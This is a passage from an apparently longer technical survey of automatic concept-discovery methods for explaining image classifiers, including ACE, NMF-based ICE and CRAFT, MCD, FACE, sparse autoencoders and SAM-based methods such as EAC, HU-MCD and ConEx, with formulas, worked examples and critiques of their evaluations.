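Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE sometimes finds several concepts that look like duplicates to a person. For example, it found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, all with similarly high scores. They don't know whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether ACE should have merged them. In rare cases, the segments in a concept did not seem to belong together, although no such concept was among the five most important for any of the 100 classes.

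Segmentation causes further errors. ACE uses the same three settings for every class, although the best number of segments depends on the class. A city scene, for example, may contain more concepts than a landscape. According to *FACE* (2025), superpixels can also break concepts into fragments and create artefacts at their boundaries.

ACE can only find concepts that correspond to a region of pixels, which excludes more abstract ones such as the number of objects in a photograph or their relative positions. Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE only on images, though they suggest that clusters of related words and phrases could serve as concepts for text.

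Similar-looking segments seem to have similar activations in networks trained on ImageNet, but *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) reports poor results for ACE on networks trained on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, and QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. On CIFAR, ACE put unrelated pieces of objects and background into the same cluster, so its concepts had almost no consistency. The paper's explanation is that activations are a worse measure of similarity in networks not trained on ImageNet. Image size may also have contributed, because dividing images into more segments often made the segments too small to be meaningful. The final experiments used only 5 segments per image and 12 clusters.

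### Resizing and grey padding

Later criticism has focused on how ACE resizes segments before passing them to the network, which distorts their proportions and removes information about their original size. Bianchi and colleagues note that, as a result, tall and wide images of the same concept may end up in different clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues conceded to a reviewer that rescaling could add noise in some settings, but said that ImageNet classifiers tolerate changes in aspect ratio fairly well, citing earlier research and their own experiments.

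This defence is weaker for images in which size matters. In *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) applied ACE to networks that classify microscope images of skin cancer. They did not enlarge the segments to a common size, because they assumed that cell size was important.

Grey padding can cause more serious errors. Grobrügge and colleagues point out that many fill colours are not neutral and can influence the network. The padding also gives each segment a sharp artificial outline, and the network may respond to the shape of this outline instead of the segment's contents.

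There is evidence of similar effects outside ACE. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), blacking out 50 SLIC superpixels significantly biased the predictions of ResNets, a common type of image network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example of a ResNet predicting "crossword puzzle" for a partly masked photograph, apparently because of the pattern of the masks. These experiments masked parts of whole photographs, while ACE pads single segments, so the results support the objection only indirectly.

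Sauter and colleagues encountered the problem in ACE itself. Their networks treated the shape of the padded segments as a sign of cancer, and the resulting concepts seemed random or meaningless. The grey areas also made TCAV scores favour the wrong class. Both problems disappeared when Sauter and colleagues trained the networks on images with random patches of grey. ACE then found several biases they had planted, including a red square in the corner of every cancer image. However, using this solution on an existing classifier requires retraining it, so the explanation would describe a different network.

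The padding may affect the importance scores even when the clusters look sensible. The published code compares a concept's padded segments with sets of ordinary photographs. The linear classifier used to compute the CAV could therefore separate the two groups partly by the grey padding, which might let a concept pass the significance test. This can't explain all of ACE's results, because the asphalt under police vans had the same kind of padding as the lettering but a much lower score. Comparing each concept with random segments that have the same padding would be a fairer test.

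Better padding would not fix the limits of clustering. *CRAFT* points out that ACE can assign each segment to only one cluster. A piece of a striped jersey may be an example of both "stripes" and "jersey", but k-means puts it in only one cluster.

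## Concepts found by decomposing a model's activations

ACE cuts photographs into patches of similar colour before the classifier processes them. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) object that these patches may not match anything the model represents. Concepts meant to explain the model should come from its activations, because its later layers receive nothing else. Researchers can also measure how much such an explanation leaves out by rebuilding the activations from the concepts and comparing the result with the original. ACE provides no such measure for the segments it discards.

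### Sharing completeness among concepts

Yeh and colleagues' completeness score was an early measure of this kind. It compares the accuracy reached using the concepts with the model's own accuracy. To compute it, they divide each photograph's activations into patches and take the dot product of each patch with each concept's direction. They set products below a threshold to zero, because a low value only means that the patch is unlike the concept. A small network then learns to rebuild the activations from the resulting values.

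Yeh and colleagues also use this procedure to discover concepts, adjusting the directions and the small network together to make the predictions as accurate as possible. Two extra terms in the objective favour concepts that lie close to their nearest patches and differ from one another, which should make them easier for people to recognise.

To find out how much each concept contributes, they divide the completeness score using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. A concept's share, called ConceptSHAP, is the average amount it adds to the score over every order in which the concepts could be added:

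$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\big].$$

Here $C$ is the full set of $m$ concepts and $S$ is the set of those already added. Suppose stripes alone give a completeness of 0.5, hooves alone give 0.3, and both together give 0.9. Stripes add 0.5 if they are added first and 0.6 if they are added second, so their share is the average, 0.55. Hooves add 0.3 or 0.4, so their share is 0.35, and the two shares sum to 0.9. In the earlier example of a model that checks for an odd number of concepts, only the last concept added increases completeness. Each concept is last equally often, so all of them get the same share.

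Yeh and colleagues compared their method with a version of ACE on artificial images with up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. Just eight people tested each method. They looked at example patches for five discovered concepts and named the shape that each concept's patches had in common. Participants identified all five relevant shapes with Yeh and colleagues' method, but only 3.0 on average with the version of ACE.

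The method also works on text. For a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Each concept corresponded to a set of ten-word fragments. In one set, the most frequent words included "worst" and "awful", and adding five of its fragments to the end of every review lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103. Adding fragments from a set full of praise instead raised it to 0.678. The concepts do affect the prediction, but almost any competent review classifier would respond to such words.

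A high completeness score shows that the concepts contain enough information to predict the label, but not that the model uses them. If zebras always stand on grass, the small network could learn to rebuild zebra-like activations from a "grass" score, even if the model relies on stripes. Training this network can also take a long time, as *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) points out.

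### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Many later methods need no extra network, because they rebuild activations by adding concepts together. They start with a table $A$ that has one row for each piece of an image and one column for each activation. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for two smaller tables, $U$ and $W$, whose product is as close as possible to $A$:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^{\top} \rVert_F^2.$$

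This expression is half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $A$ and those of the product. Each column of $W$ is the direction of one concept, so it has the same role as a CAV. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one piece. All entries of $U$ and $W$ must be non-negative.

For example, take three pieces of a car photograph and a layer with three activations:

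$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 6 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last table lists the two concepts, (2, 0, 1) for "wheel" and (0, 3, 1) for "window". The first piece is a wheel and the second is a window. The third contains one unit of wheel and two units of window, but k-means would have to assign it to a single cluster. Real activations never fit this neatly, and the concepts do not explain the difference that remains.

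Ruling out negative numbers suits the many networks whose activations are never below zero. It also means concepts can only add to one another, as the parts of an object do. The main alternative, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the directions along which activations vary most. PCA allows negative amounts, so it might describe a car door as a lot of one concept minus some of another, which is hard to picture.

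To solve the problem, a computer improves one table while holding the other fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. It may stop at a solution that is not the best one overall. *CRAFT* also notes that the solution is generally not unique, so several sets of concepts may describe the same activations equally well.

### ICE

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaces the clustering in ACE with NMF. The method, ICE, works on the grid of activations in a late layer, so it does not need to cut out, enlarge or pad segments. A seven-by-seven grid, for example, provides 49 rows of the table for each photograph. The amounts of a concept across the grid also show where it appears in the photograph.

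ICE normally uses the last grid in the network. After this grid, many networks only average the positions and multiply the result by fixed weights. In these networks, each concept therefore has an exact weight for the class, which is the same for every photograph.

To measure fidelity, Zhang and colleagues ran the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network and compared the predictions with the original ones. They tested 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA came closest to the original predictions, followed by NMF and then k-means. With 30 or more concepts, using the activations rebuilt by PCA or NMF lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2–5%.

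The methods ranked differently when people had to recognise the concepts. In a study with 157 participants, each question showed a photograph with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts the region belonged to. For a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, participants chose correctly 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with k-means and 38% with PCA, compared with 20% for guessing. NMF did better than PCA on all three networks in the study, but its advantage over k-means was statistically significant on only one. The PCA group for ResNet-50 was about as confident as the other two groups, even though it chose correctly much less often.

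### CRAFT

CRAFT also uses NMF, but on the activations of rectangular crops. It collects the photographs that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies, because the aim is to explain the model, not the labels. It takes random crops of these photographs and enlarges each to full size. Modern networks often train on such crops, so they should cause fewer artefacts than ACE's grey padding. CRAFT averages the activations over each crop before factorising them.

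According to *CRAFT*, ICE would treat grass at the top and bottom of an image as separate concepts, and this averaging fixes that flaw. The criticism seems too strong, since ICE uses the same set of directions at every position. ICE would separate the two only if the network's activations for grass depended on where the grass was.

Concepts from a late layer can be hard to interpret because the network gradually merges everything that belongs to a class. CRAFT lets users split such a concept by taking the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorising their activations in an earlier layer. When asked to find the one crop in five that did not belong, laypeople were right 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% with the narrower ones. Machine-learning experts improved from 70% to 75%, which could be due to chance. When participants had to match a crop to the original concept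 or the narrower one, both groups chose the narrower one about 75% of the time.

CRAFT ranks concepts by total Sobol indices, which take the size of an effect into account, unlike TCAV scores. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the logit. After many repetitions, it calculates

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

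where $Y$ is the logit, $M_i$ is the random number for concept $i$, and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. The top of the fraction is how much the logit varies on average when only concept $i$ changes. If $Y = 6M_1 + 2M_2$, the two concepts cause variation in the ratio 36 to 4, so their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. TCAV would give both concepts a score of 1 if the same held for every photograph.

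A Sobol index has no sign, however, so users have to check separately whether a concept counts for or against the class. For example, the logit $6M_1 - 2M_2$ has the same indices as $6M_1 + 2M_2$, although its second concept counts against the class. In tests on more than 100,000 images, inserting or deleting concepts in order of their Sobol indices changed the logit faster than using the order of their TCAV scores.

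CRAFT can also explain single predictions by mapping where each concept occurs in the image. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts appeared to be dirt and ski trousers, both common in photographs of people with shovels. These concepts explain the error better than a highlighted region would, but people chose the names "dirt" and "ski trousers" by interpreting example crops.

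CRAFT also repeated the prediction-guessing study of Colin and colleagues, this time with concept-based methods. The table shows how accurately people guessed the classifier's predictions, as a multiple of the accuracy without explanations.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
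| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped most with huskies and wolves. Much of this benefit came from combining concepts with maps, since the concepts alone did little better than the best saliency method. On the leaves, the differences between CRAFT and saliency maps were tiny. On the foxes, people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation.

### MCD and the leftover part

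NMF and PCA represent each concept as a single direction. But dog fur varies in colour, length and texture, so a network may need several directions to represent it. In MCD, Vielhaben and colleagues therefore define a concept as a subspace, meaning all the points reachable by combining a set of directions. One direction gives a line and two give a plane, but an MCD concept can have dozens of directions.

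MCD first uses sparse subspace clustering, which approximates the activation vector at each grid position as a combination of as few other vectors as possible. Vectors in the same subspace are the most useful for this, so the algorithm links each vector to the ones used to approximate it, then groups linked vectors into clusters. MCD then applies PCA to each cluster and keeps the main directions as the basis of the concept.

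The concepts rarely span the whole activation space. MCD keeps all directions orthogonal to every concept as a leftover subspace, so no part of the activations is lost. If the concepts do not overlap, any set of activations splits into exactly one part per concept and one leftover part.

If the remaining layers are linear, the logit splits in the same way. Take a layer with the activations (3, 4, 1) and the class weights (2, −1, 1). If the first concept covers the first activation, the second concept covers the second, and the third activation is left over, the logit is

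$$\underbrace{3 \times 2}_{\text{first concept}} + \underbrace{4 \times (-1)}_{\text{second concept}} + \underbrace{1 \times 1}_{\text{leftover}} = 6 - 4 + 1 = 3.$$

A real classifier usually adds a constant to this sum. The second concept has the highest activation but lowers the logit. Because a concept can be strongly present and still lower the logit, MCD draws one map of where the concept is present and another of what it contributes to the logit.

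Vielhaben and colleagues also define completeness without using accuracy. Their score is the share of the class weights $w$ that lies within the concepts:

$$\eta_{\text{MCD}} = 1 - \frac{|w^{\perp}|^2}{|w|^2},$$

where $w^{\perp}$ is the part of the weights in the leftover subspace. In the example, $|w|^2$ is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the leftover part is 1, so the score is about 0.83. The leftover subspace still provides a third of the logit for this photograph. The score depends only on the weights, so a high value does not guarantee that the leftover part is small for every prediction.

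On ten ImageNet classes, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5, while PCA needed 146.7. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that MCD is far more concise. It gives people fewer concepts to look at, but each one had about 44 dimensions on average, so together they used roughly 210 dimensions, more than PCA did. A completeness of 0.5 also leaves half of the squared weights unexplained.

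The number of concepts needed also depends on the network. For the class "beach wagon", five MCD concepts reached a completeness of 0.89 on one ResNet-50 but only 0.49 on another trained with a different procedure.

To test faithfulness, Vielhaben and colleagues removed the concepts from photographs one at a time, starting with the most important, and filled the gaps with plausible image content instead of grey. They plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed, which makes methods with regions of different sizes easier to compare. Accuracy fell faster with MCD than with ACE. Part of this advantage may come from MCD ranking concepts separately for each photograph, while ACE used one ranking for the whole class.

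### Dictionary learning

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) show in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that k-means, PCA and NMF are all forms of dictionary learning. Each method approximates a table of activations by multiplying a table of amounts by a table of directions, called the dictionary. The methods differ only in the restrictions they place on the two tables.

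The next table gives Fel and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50. Reconstruction error measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. Instability measures how much the concepts change when the method runs on different photographs. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Restriction | Reconstruction error | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each piece has exactly one concept | 0.66 | 0.08 |
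| PCA | Directions are at right angles | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| NMF | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.14 |

PCA is the most accurate because its restriction limits it the least, but its concepts are much less stable. It can also miss a feature that hardly varies. For example, if every photograph of a dog shows its head, PCA may find no "head" concept. Fel and colleagues recommend NMF as a compromise, and the recognition results for ICE also support NMF.

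This shared framework separates finding concepts from ranking them. A concept may help rebuild activations without affecting the prediction, as grass might in photographs of St Bernards. Fel and colleagues therefore adapt seven methods for ranking pixels to rank concepts. They prove that four of these give the best possible order for insertion and deletion tests in the layer just before the logits, where each concept adds to or subtracts from the result.

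They also rank concepts for individual photographs, which can show that a network makes the same prediction for different reasons. For the class "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the photographs. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends the framework to concept bottleneck models, which also combine concepts using non-negative scores.

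### FACE

NMF tries to match the activations, but small errors in the activations may matter a great deal to the prediction. *FACE* (2025) addresses this by adding the model's predictions to the calculation:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^{\top} \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q).$$

Here $p$ is the set of class probabilities the model computes from the original activations, and $q$ is the set it computes from the rebuilt ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much they differ and is zero if they are identical. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to this difference.

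A small reconstruction error alone gives some control over the predictions, although *FACE* claims it gives none. Kůr and colleagues prove that the error in the output is at most the reconstruction error times a constant, which depends on how strongly the remaining layers respond to changes. In their tests on a ResNet-50, the actual error was about a quarter of this limit just before the final layer. The limit may still be too loose to guarantee that a particular prediction stays the same, and the *FACE* experiments suggest that it is too loose in practice.

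Of the "train" photographs that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly, it classified only 40% correctly from activations rebuilt by CRAFT. With activations rebuilt by FACE, it stayed correct on every photograph in all the classes shown. The next table gives the ImageNet results for the same network. The deletion score is based on how much accuracy falls as the most important concepts are removed from the activations, so higher is better.

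| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |

ICE rebuilt the activations most accurately but changed the predictions most, which supports including predictions in the calculation. FACE's low KL divergence is less surprising, because FACE was designed to minimise it. Its deletion score is stronger evidence, because FACE does not optimise that score directly. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, FACE's advantage over CRAFT was much smaller (0.635 against 0.604).

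FACE sometimes gives a different explanation from earlier methods. For a rabbit, CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept, while FACE ranked the fur on the body highest. For portraits of people with grey hair, CRAFT highlighted the hair, while FACE highlighted facial features. *FACE* concludes that the network relies on the face. FACE's better deletion scores make this plausible, but changing the hair and the face separately would test it more directly.

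The results cover only photographs that the networks classified correctly, so they do not show how well FACE explains mistakes. The researchers also did not test whether people understand the concepts FACE finds.

### Sparse autoencoders

ICE, CRAFT and FACE usually analyse one class at a time, which makes classes hard to compare. *FaCT* (2025) gives the example of a photograph that a network could classify as either basketball or volleyball. CRAFT produced a separate set of concepts for each class, and both sets seemed to include the floor, but the explanation did not link the two floor concepts. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) keeps CRAFT's factorisation but measures how much each concept shifts the model's output from one class towards another.

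A sparse autoencoder can learn one large dictionary for all classes. It is a small network that copies a set of activations through a much wider middle layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Each unit is a candidate concept. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a standard version that expands 768 activations $x$ into 8,192 units $z$ and then rebuilds the activations as $\hat{x}$:

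$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the average size of $z$, which pushes most units towards zero. In dictionary learning terms, $z$ holds the amounts and $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds the directions.

*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. The autoencoder processes each patch of an image separately, so it can show where a concept occurs. During training, the first group of units must rebuild the activations by itself, and so must each successively larger group that includes it. This encourages the early units to represent broad concepts and the later ones to add detail.

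Wittenmayer and colleagues then look for concepts that almost always appear with a broader one in the same patch. For example, they found that "sailboat" belongs under "ship". CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so they can also name a concept automatically by finding words close to its direction. Networks trained only on class labels have no such link to language.

CFM scored 0.465 on a measure of how consistently a concept highlights the same kind of thing, while two earlier methods scored about 0.30. Five people also rated each of about 1,000 concepts, and Wittenmayer and colleagues report that most were highly consistent. Classifiers that used the concepts in place of CLIP's own activations had competitive accuracy.

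### Directions that nobody can name

The main drawback of reading concepts from activations is that a direction may affect the model's predictions without corresponding to anything a person can name. The image pieces in which the direction is strongest may have nothing obvious in common. In the ICE study, for example, the PCA concepts preserved the predictions best but were the hardest to recognise.

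Researchers disagree about whether a method should favour concepts that people can recognise. Yeh and colleagues build this preference into their calculation. They say that if a set of concepts has a high completeness score but makes no sense to people, the model may be relying on something hard to explain. Vielhaben and colleagues leave the preference out of MCD because it could make a model look more understandable than it is. They accept that MCD may confuse non-experts as a result.

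The better choice depends on the purpose. An auditor looking for hidden faults needs to know that an important direction exists, even if it has no name. Someone who wants to know why a photograph was misclassified learns little from a concept that nobody can describe.

Some recent methods try to reduce this drawback. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) links the decomposition of an unchanged classifier to language. Grobrügge and colleagues combine MCD with segments from SAM to make the concepts easier to recognise.

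## Concepts found with the Segment Anything Model

Some methods use the Segment Anything Model (SAM) to outline things in an image that people already recognise, then measure how much each one matters to the classifier. Methods that decompose activations start from the classifier instead, so people have to work out what each direction means.

Meta released the Segment Anything Model (SAM) in 2023. If a user marks a point or draws a box in a photograph, SAM returns the outline of the object there. It can also divide a whole photograph into segments without any marks. SAM does not name the segments, and it has no access to the classifier being explained.

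### The case for better outlines

The argument for SAM is that its outlines usually line up with objects, while the regions used by earlier methods may not. A superpixel, for example, may contain half of a white dog together with the snow behind it. MCD does not use superpixels, but it draws its maps on the coarse grid of a late layer, and Grobrügge and colleagues object that the enlarged maps look blocky and may not line up with any object. In user studies, people recognised SAM-based concepts more often than those of ACE or MCD, which Grobrügge and colleagues attribute to SAM's training on outlines that people had annotated.

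A segment can be easy to recognise and still be irrelevant to the prediction. Grobrügge and colleagues address this problem separately, using SAM to propose candidate segments and the classifier's activations to determine their importance. A segment the classifier ignores should then get a score near zero.

A low score can rule out an irrelevant segment, but scoring can't add a feature that SAM never outlined. The approach therefore suits classifiers that rely on features SAM can outline, and users don't know in advance whether theirs does.

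### EAC and the segments of one photograph

*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses SAM to explain one prediction at a time. Its method, EAC, runs SAM on a photograph and uses Shapley values to divide the credit for the prediction among the segments. It calculates these values from the probability of the predicted class when only some of the segments are visible. Yeh and colleagues had used Shapley values to divide a completeness score among concepts.

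Suppose SAM finds two segments in a photograph of a dog, the head and the grass. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 with both hidden, 0.7 with only the head visible, 0.2 with only the grass visible and 0.9 with both. The head adds 0.6 if it appears first and 0.7 if it appears after the grass. The grass adds 0.1 or 0.2. Their shares are the averages:

$$\phi_{\text{head}} = \frac{(0.7 - 0.1) + (0.9 - 0.2)}{2} = 0.65, \qquad \phi_{\text{grass}} = \frac{(0.2 - 0.1) + (0.9 - 0.7)}{2} = 0.15.$$

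The two shares add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. EAC then shows the user the photograph with only the selected segments visible. Its formula selects the set with the largest total share, which, taken literally, includes segments that contribute very little, such as the grass.

Two segments require only four versions of the photograph, but 20 segments would require more than a million. EAC therefore estimates the shares from 50,000 samples. Even so, Sun and colleagues needed more than 24 hours per photograph when they ran every sample through the original classifier, a ResNet-50.

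To save time, they replace the classifier with a surrogate, a small network that imitates it on versions of this one photograph. The surrogate's input is a list $b$ with a 1 for each visible segment and a 0 for each hidden one. In the example, (1, 0) means that the head is visible and the grass is hidden. A small trainable part, $h$, converts this list into the features that the classifier would have computed just before its last layer. The classifier's own last layer then converts the features into a prediction:

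$$f'(b) = f_{\text{last}}(h(b)).$$

To train the surrogate, EAC hides different combinations of segments, records the classifier's probabilities and adjusts $h$ until the surrogate's probabilities are similar, keeping the last layer fixed. The surrogate only has to match the classifier on one photograph, so it can be much simpler, but EAC has to train a new surrogate for each photograph.

The surrogate made the method more than 350 times faster on ImageNet, at about 245 seconds per photograph. A simpler linear surrogate took 36 seconds but did worse on insertion and deletion tests. A surrogate with the same design but its own last layer took 288 seconds and did far worse, which suggests that sharing the layer matters.

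Sun and colleagues give no test scores for the original classifier because they considered it too slow to be practical, so readers can't tell how far the surrogate's Shapley values are from the classifier's own. The surrogate also learns from photographs with parts missing. If the classifier responds to the shape of a hole, the surrogate will learn that response, and EAC will attribute it to the missing segment.

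Sun and colleagues describe EAC as model-agnostic, meaning that it can explain any classifier. It does work with any classifier design, but it reuses the classifier's last layer and so needs access to that layer's weights. Someone who can only submit photographs and read the predictions could not use EAC in this form.

### Concepts that recur across photographs

If EAC explains two dog photographs, it may highlight the head in both, but SAM returns the heads as separate, unnamed segments and EAC does not connect them. A user could learn that the head mattered in each photograph, but EAC does not calculate how much heads matter to the class "dog". Its explanations resemble saliency maps with cleaner regions.

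Sun and colleagues say their method, EAC, is the first to use SAM for concept-based explanations. Grobrügge and colleagues later made a similar claim about extracting concepts with SAM. Both claims depend on the definition of a concept. If any meaningful region of a photograph counts, EAC came first. Grobrügge and colleagues define a concept more narrowly, as a pattern that several photographs share, and they describe EAC's concepts as regions within single images. Their claim to be first is plausible only under this definition.

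HU-MCD, by Grobrügge and colleagues, connects segments from different photographs by comparing their activations. ConEx connects them by searching for the same phrase in every photograph.

### HU-MCD and layer-wise masking

Grobrügge and colleagues applied HU-MCD (human-understandable multi-dimensional concept discovery) to a ResNet-50 and ten ImageNet classes, using 400 training photographs per class. They ran the largest version of SAM on each photograph, chose the finest segmentation, and kept every segment that covered at least 1% of the photograph.

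HU-MCD then groups the segments with the same clustering method as MCD. ACE always uses 25 clusters, but HU-MCD uses the average number of segments per photograph. If SAM finds an average of 12 segments per photograph of an ox, HU-MCD makes 12 clusters. This rule is less arbitrary than a fixed number, although it assumes that a class has about as many concepts as one of its photographs has segments. Each cluster becomes a concept with several directions, and MCD's decomposition divides the logit among the concepts and a leftover part.

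HU-MCD needs activations for each irregularly shaped image segment before it can cluster the segments. ACE pads the area around a segment with grey. To avoid this, Grobrügge and colleagues considered filling the area with plausible image content, but that may bring back what the mask was meant to hide. They instead chose layer-wise masking, which Balasubramanian and Feizi published in 2023.

Layer-wise masking suits convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. A convolutional layer slides a small window over its input and calculates each new value from the numbers inside the window. The network receives the photograph at its normal size and a mask that marks the segment's pixels. After each layer, the technique keeps the values that depend on the segment and discards those that depend only on pixels outside it, then repeats this with a matching mask in the next layer. The segment keeps its original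 position and size and needs no grey padding.

The edges of the mask are harder to handle, because a window there covers both visible and hidden pixels. Discarding every value computed from such a window shrinks the segment. With a three-by-three window, the segment loses one position on every side in each layer, so one 14 positions wide would vanish after seven layers if the grid stayed the same size. Keeping these values lets information about the hidden area leak in, and the leak grows with every layer.

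Balasubramanian and Feizi's solution is to fill a narrow border around the segment with the average of the nearest visible pixels. Grobrügge and colleagues point out that this works badly with outlines as precise as SAM's. If the outline follows the edge of a car tyre exactly, the border takes on the colour of the rubber. The network may then receive a uniform dark patch without the round edge, which is much of what makes the patch look like a tyre.

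HU-MCD therefore gives the first layer the whole photograph and starts masking only after that layer. The first layer of a ResNet-50 has a window of seven by seven pixels, so its values at the edge of a segment can include about three pixels of the real surroundings, which is enough to preserve the edge of the tyre.

The same exception could cause trouble when the segment is a large background, such as the sky around an aeroplane, because a thin band beyond its edge would reveal the aeroplane's outline. If a segment covers more than 25% of the photograph, HU-MCD therefore shrinks it by the width of the window. Grobrügge and colleagues call the strategy pragmatic and "not flawless". For example, the outline of an aeroplane surrounded by a smaller patch of sky could still show.

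In the main comparison, HU-MCD also did better than ACE and MCD on insertion and deletion tests. But this comparison changed both the segments and the masking, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. Running ACE with SAM's outlines and ACE's usual grey padding would help separate the two effects.

### ConEx and concepts with names

HU-MCD groups similar segments, and people still have to name the groups. ConEx starts with names, which Elisha and colleagues get by asking a language model, GPT-4o, to list visual attributes that distinguish each class. For golden retrievers, the list included "floppy ears", "black nose", "wavy fur" and "friendly expression".

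ConEx then looks for each attribute in photographs of the class using GroundedSAM, which combines two networks. Grounding DINO draws boxes around the things that match a phrase, and SAM turns the boxes into exact outlines. If nothing matches, GroundedSAM should return no outline.

Two filters remove unsuitable attributes. The occurrence filter removes an attribute if GroundedSAM finds it in fewer than 15% of the class's photographs. The coverage filter compares the attributes' outlines with the outline of the whole object, which GroundedSAM finds from the class name. Their overlap, measured by Jaccard similarity, must average at least 20%. The published formula calculates this overlap for all of a class's attributes together, so it is unclear from the formula how a single attribute could fail.

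After filtering, ConEx had 3,602 concepts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 348 for a collection of 200 bird species. On ImageNet, the remaining concepts covered 37% of the object on average. Raising both thresholds to 40% left 1,022 concepts, and lowering them to 5% and 10% gave 5,835. Both changes worsened the insertion and deletion scores.

The coverage filter also favours concepts that lie on the object. Grass cannot overlap with the outline of a dog, and a language model asked to describe golden retrievers is unlikely to mention grass. ConEx is therefore poorly suited to finding backgrounds that a classifier relies on by mistake. Elisha and colleagues also note the related risk that social biases in the language model could carry over into the explanations.

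For each remaining concept, ConEx builds a difference-of-means CAV from 100 segments that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts. Less background enters these CAVs than earlier ones, because most of it lies outside the segment outlines. Unlike in ACE, any effect of the masking that the two groups share should also cancel out, because both consist of masked segments.

Elisha and colleagues tested the first benefit by comparing each CAV with the activations of segments it had not been built from. The average cosine similarity was 0.68 for CAVs built from segments and 0.59 for those built from full images. This test favours CAVs from segments, since the new examples were segments too. On a ResNet-50, the similarity rose from 0.55 with 10 segments in each group to 0.68 with 50, then only slightly to 0.71 with 200.

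For convolutional networks, ConEx also uses layer-wise masking, but in the first layer it fills the segment's border with the average of nearby visible pixels. Grobrügge and colleagues avoid this step in HU-MCD because it can erase the edge of a tyre. Elisha and colleagues argue that limiting the fill to one early layer preserves fine boundaries and keeps the surroundings out. In effect, ConEx risks some damage to the segment's shape to prevent the leakage from the surroundings that HU-MCD allows.

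Once ConEx has its CAVs, it can explain a prediction without GroundedSAM. It locates the concept in a new photograph using the classifier's own activations, much as Visual-TCAV does. The resulting map shows where the classifier detects "yellow beak", which may differ from the area a segmentation model would outline.

ConEx multiplies this map by a second one that shows which regions affected the prediction. The second map comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network and divides the logit among the activations. A region stands out only if the classifier detects the concept there and the region affected the prediction.

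Finally, ConEx blacks out the region where it detected the concept and measures how much the class probability falls:

$$w_k = \frac{p(x) - p(x \setminus k)}{p(x)}.$$

If hiding the beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.8 to 0.2, the weight is 0.75. The final explanation is the weighted sum of all the class's concept maps. Averaging the concept maps over many photographs gives a global score for each concept.

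Blacking out parts of a photograph brings back the artificial holes that layer-wise masking was supposed to avoid. Elisha and colleagues repeated their tests with noise, blur and pieces of other photographs as the fill, and ConEx still scored better than the other methods. The ranking of the methods therefore seems robust to the choice of fill, but the weight of a particular concept in a particular photograph could still depend on it.

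### What an outline leaves out

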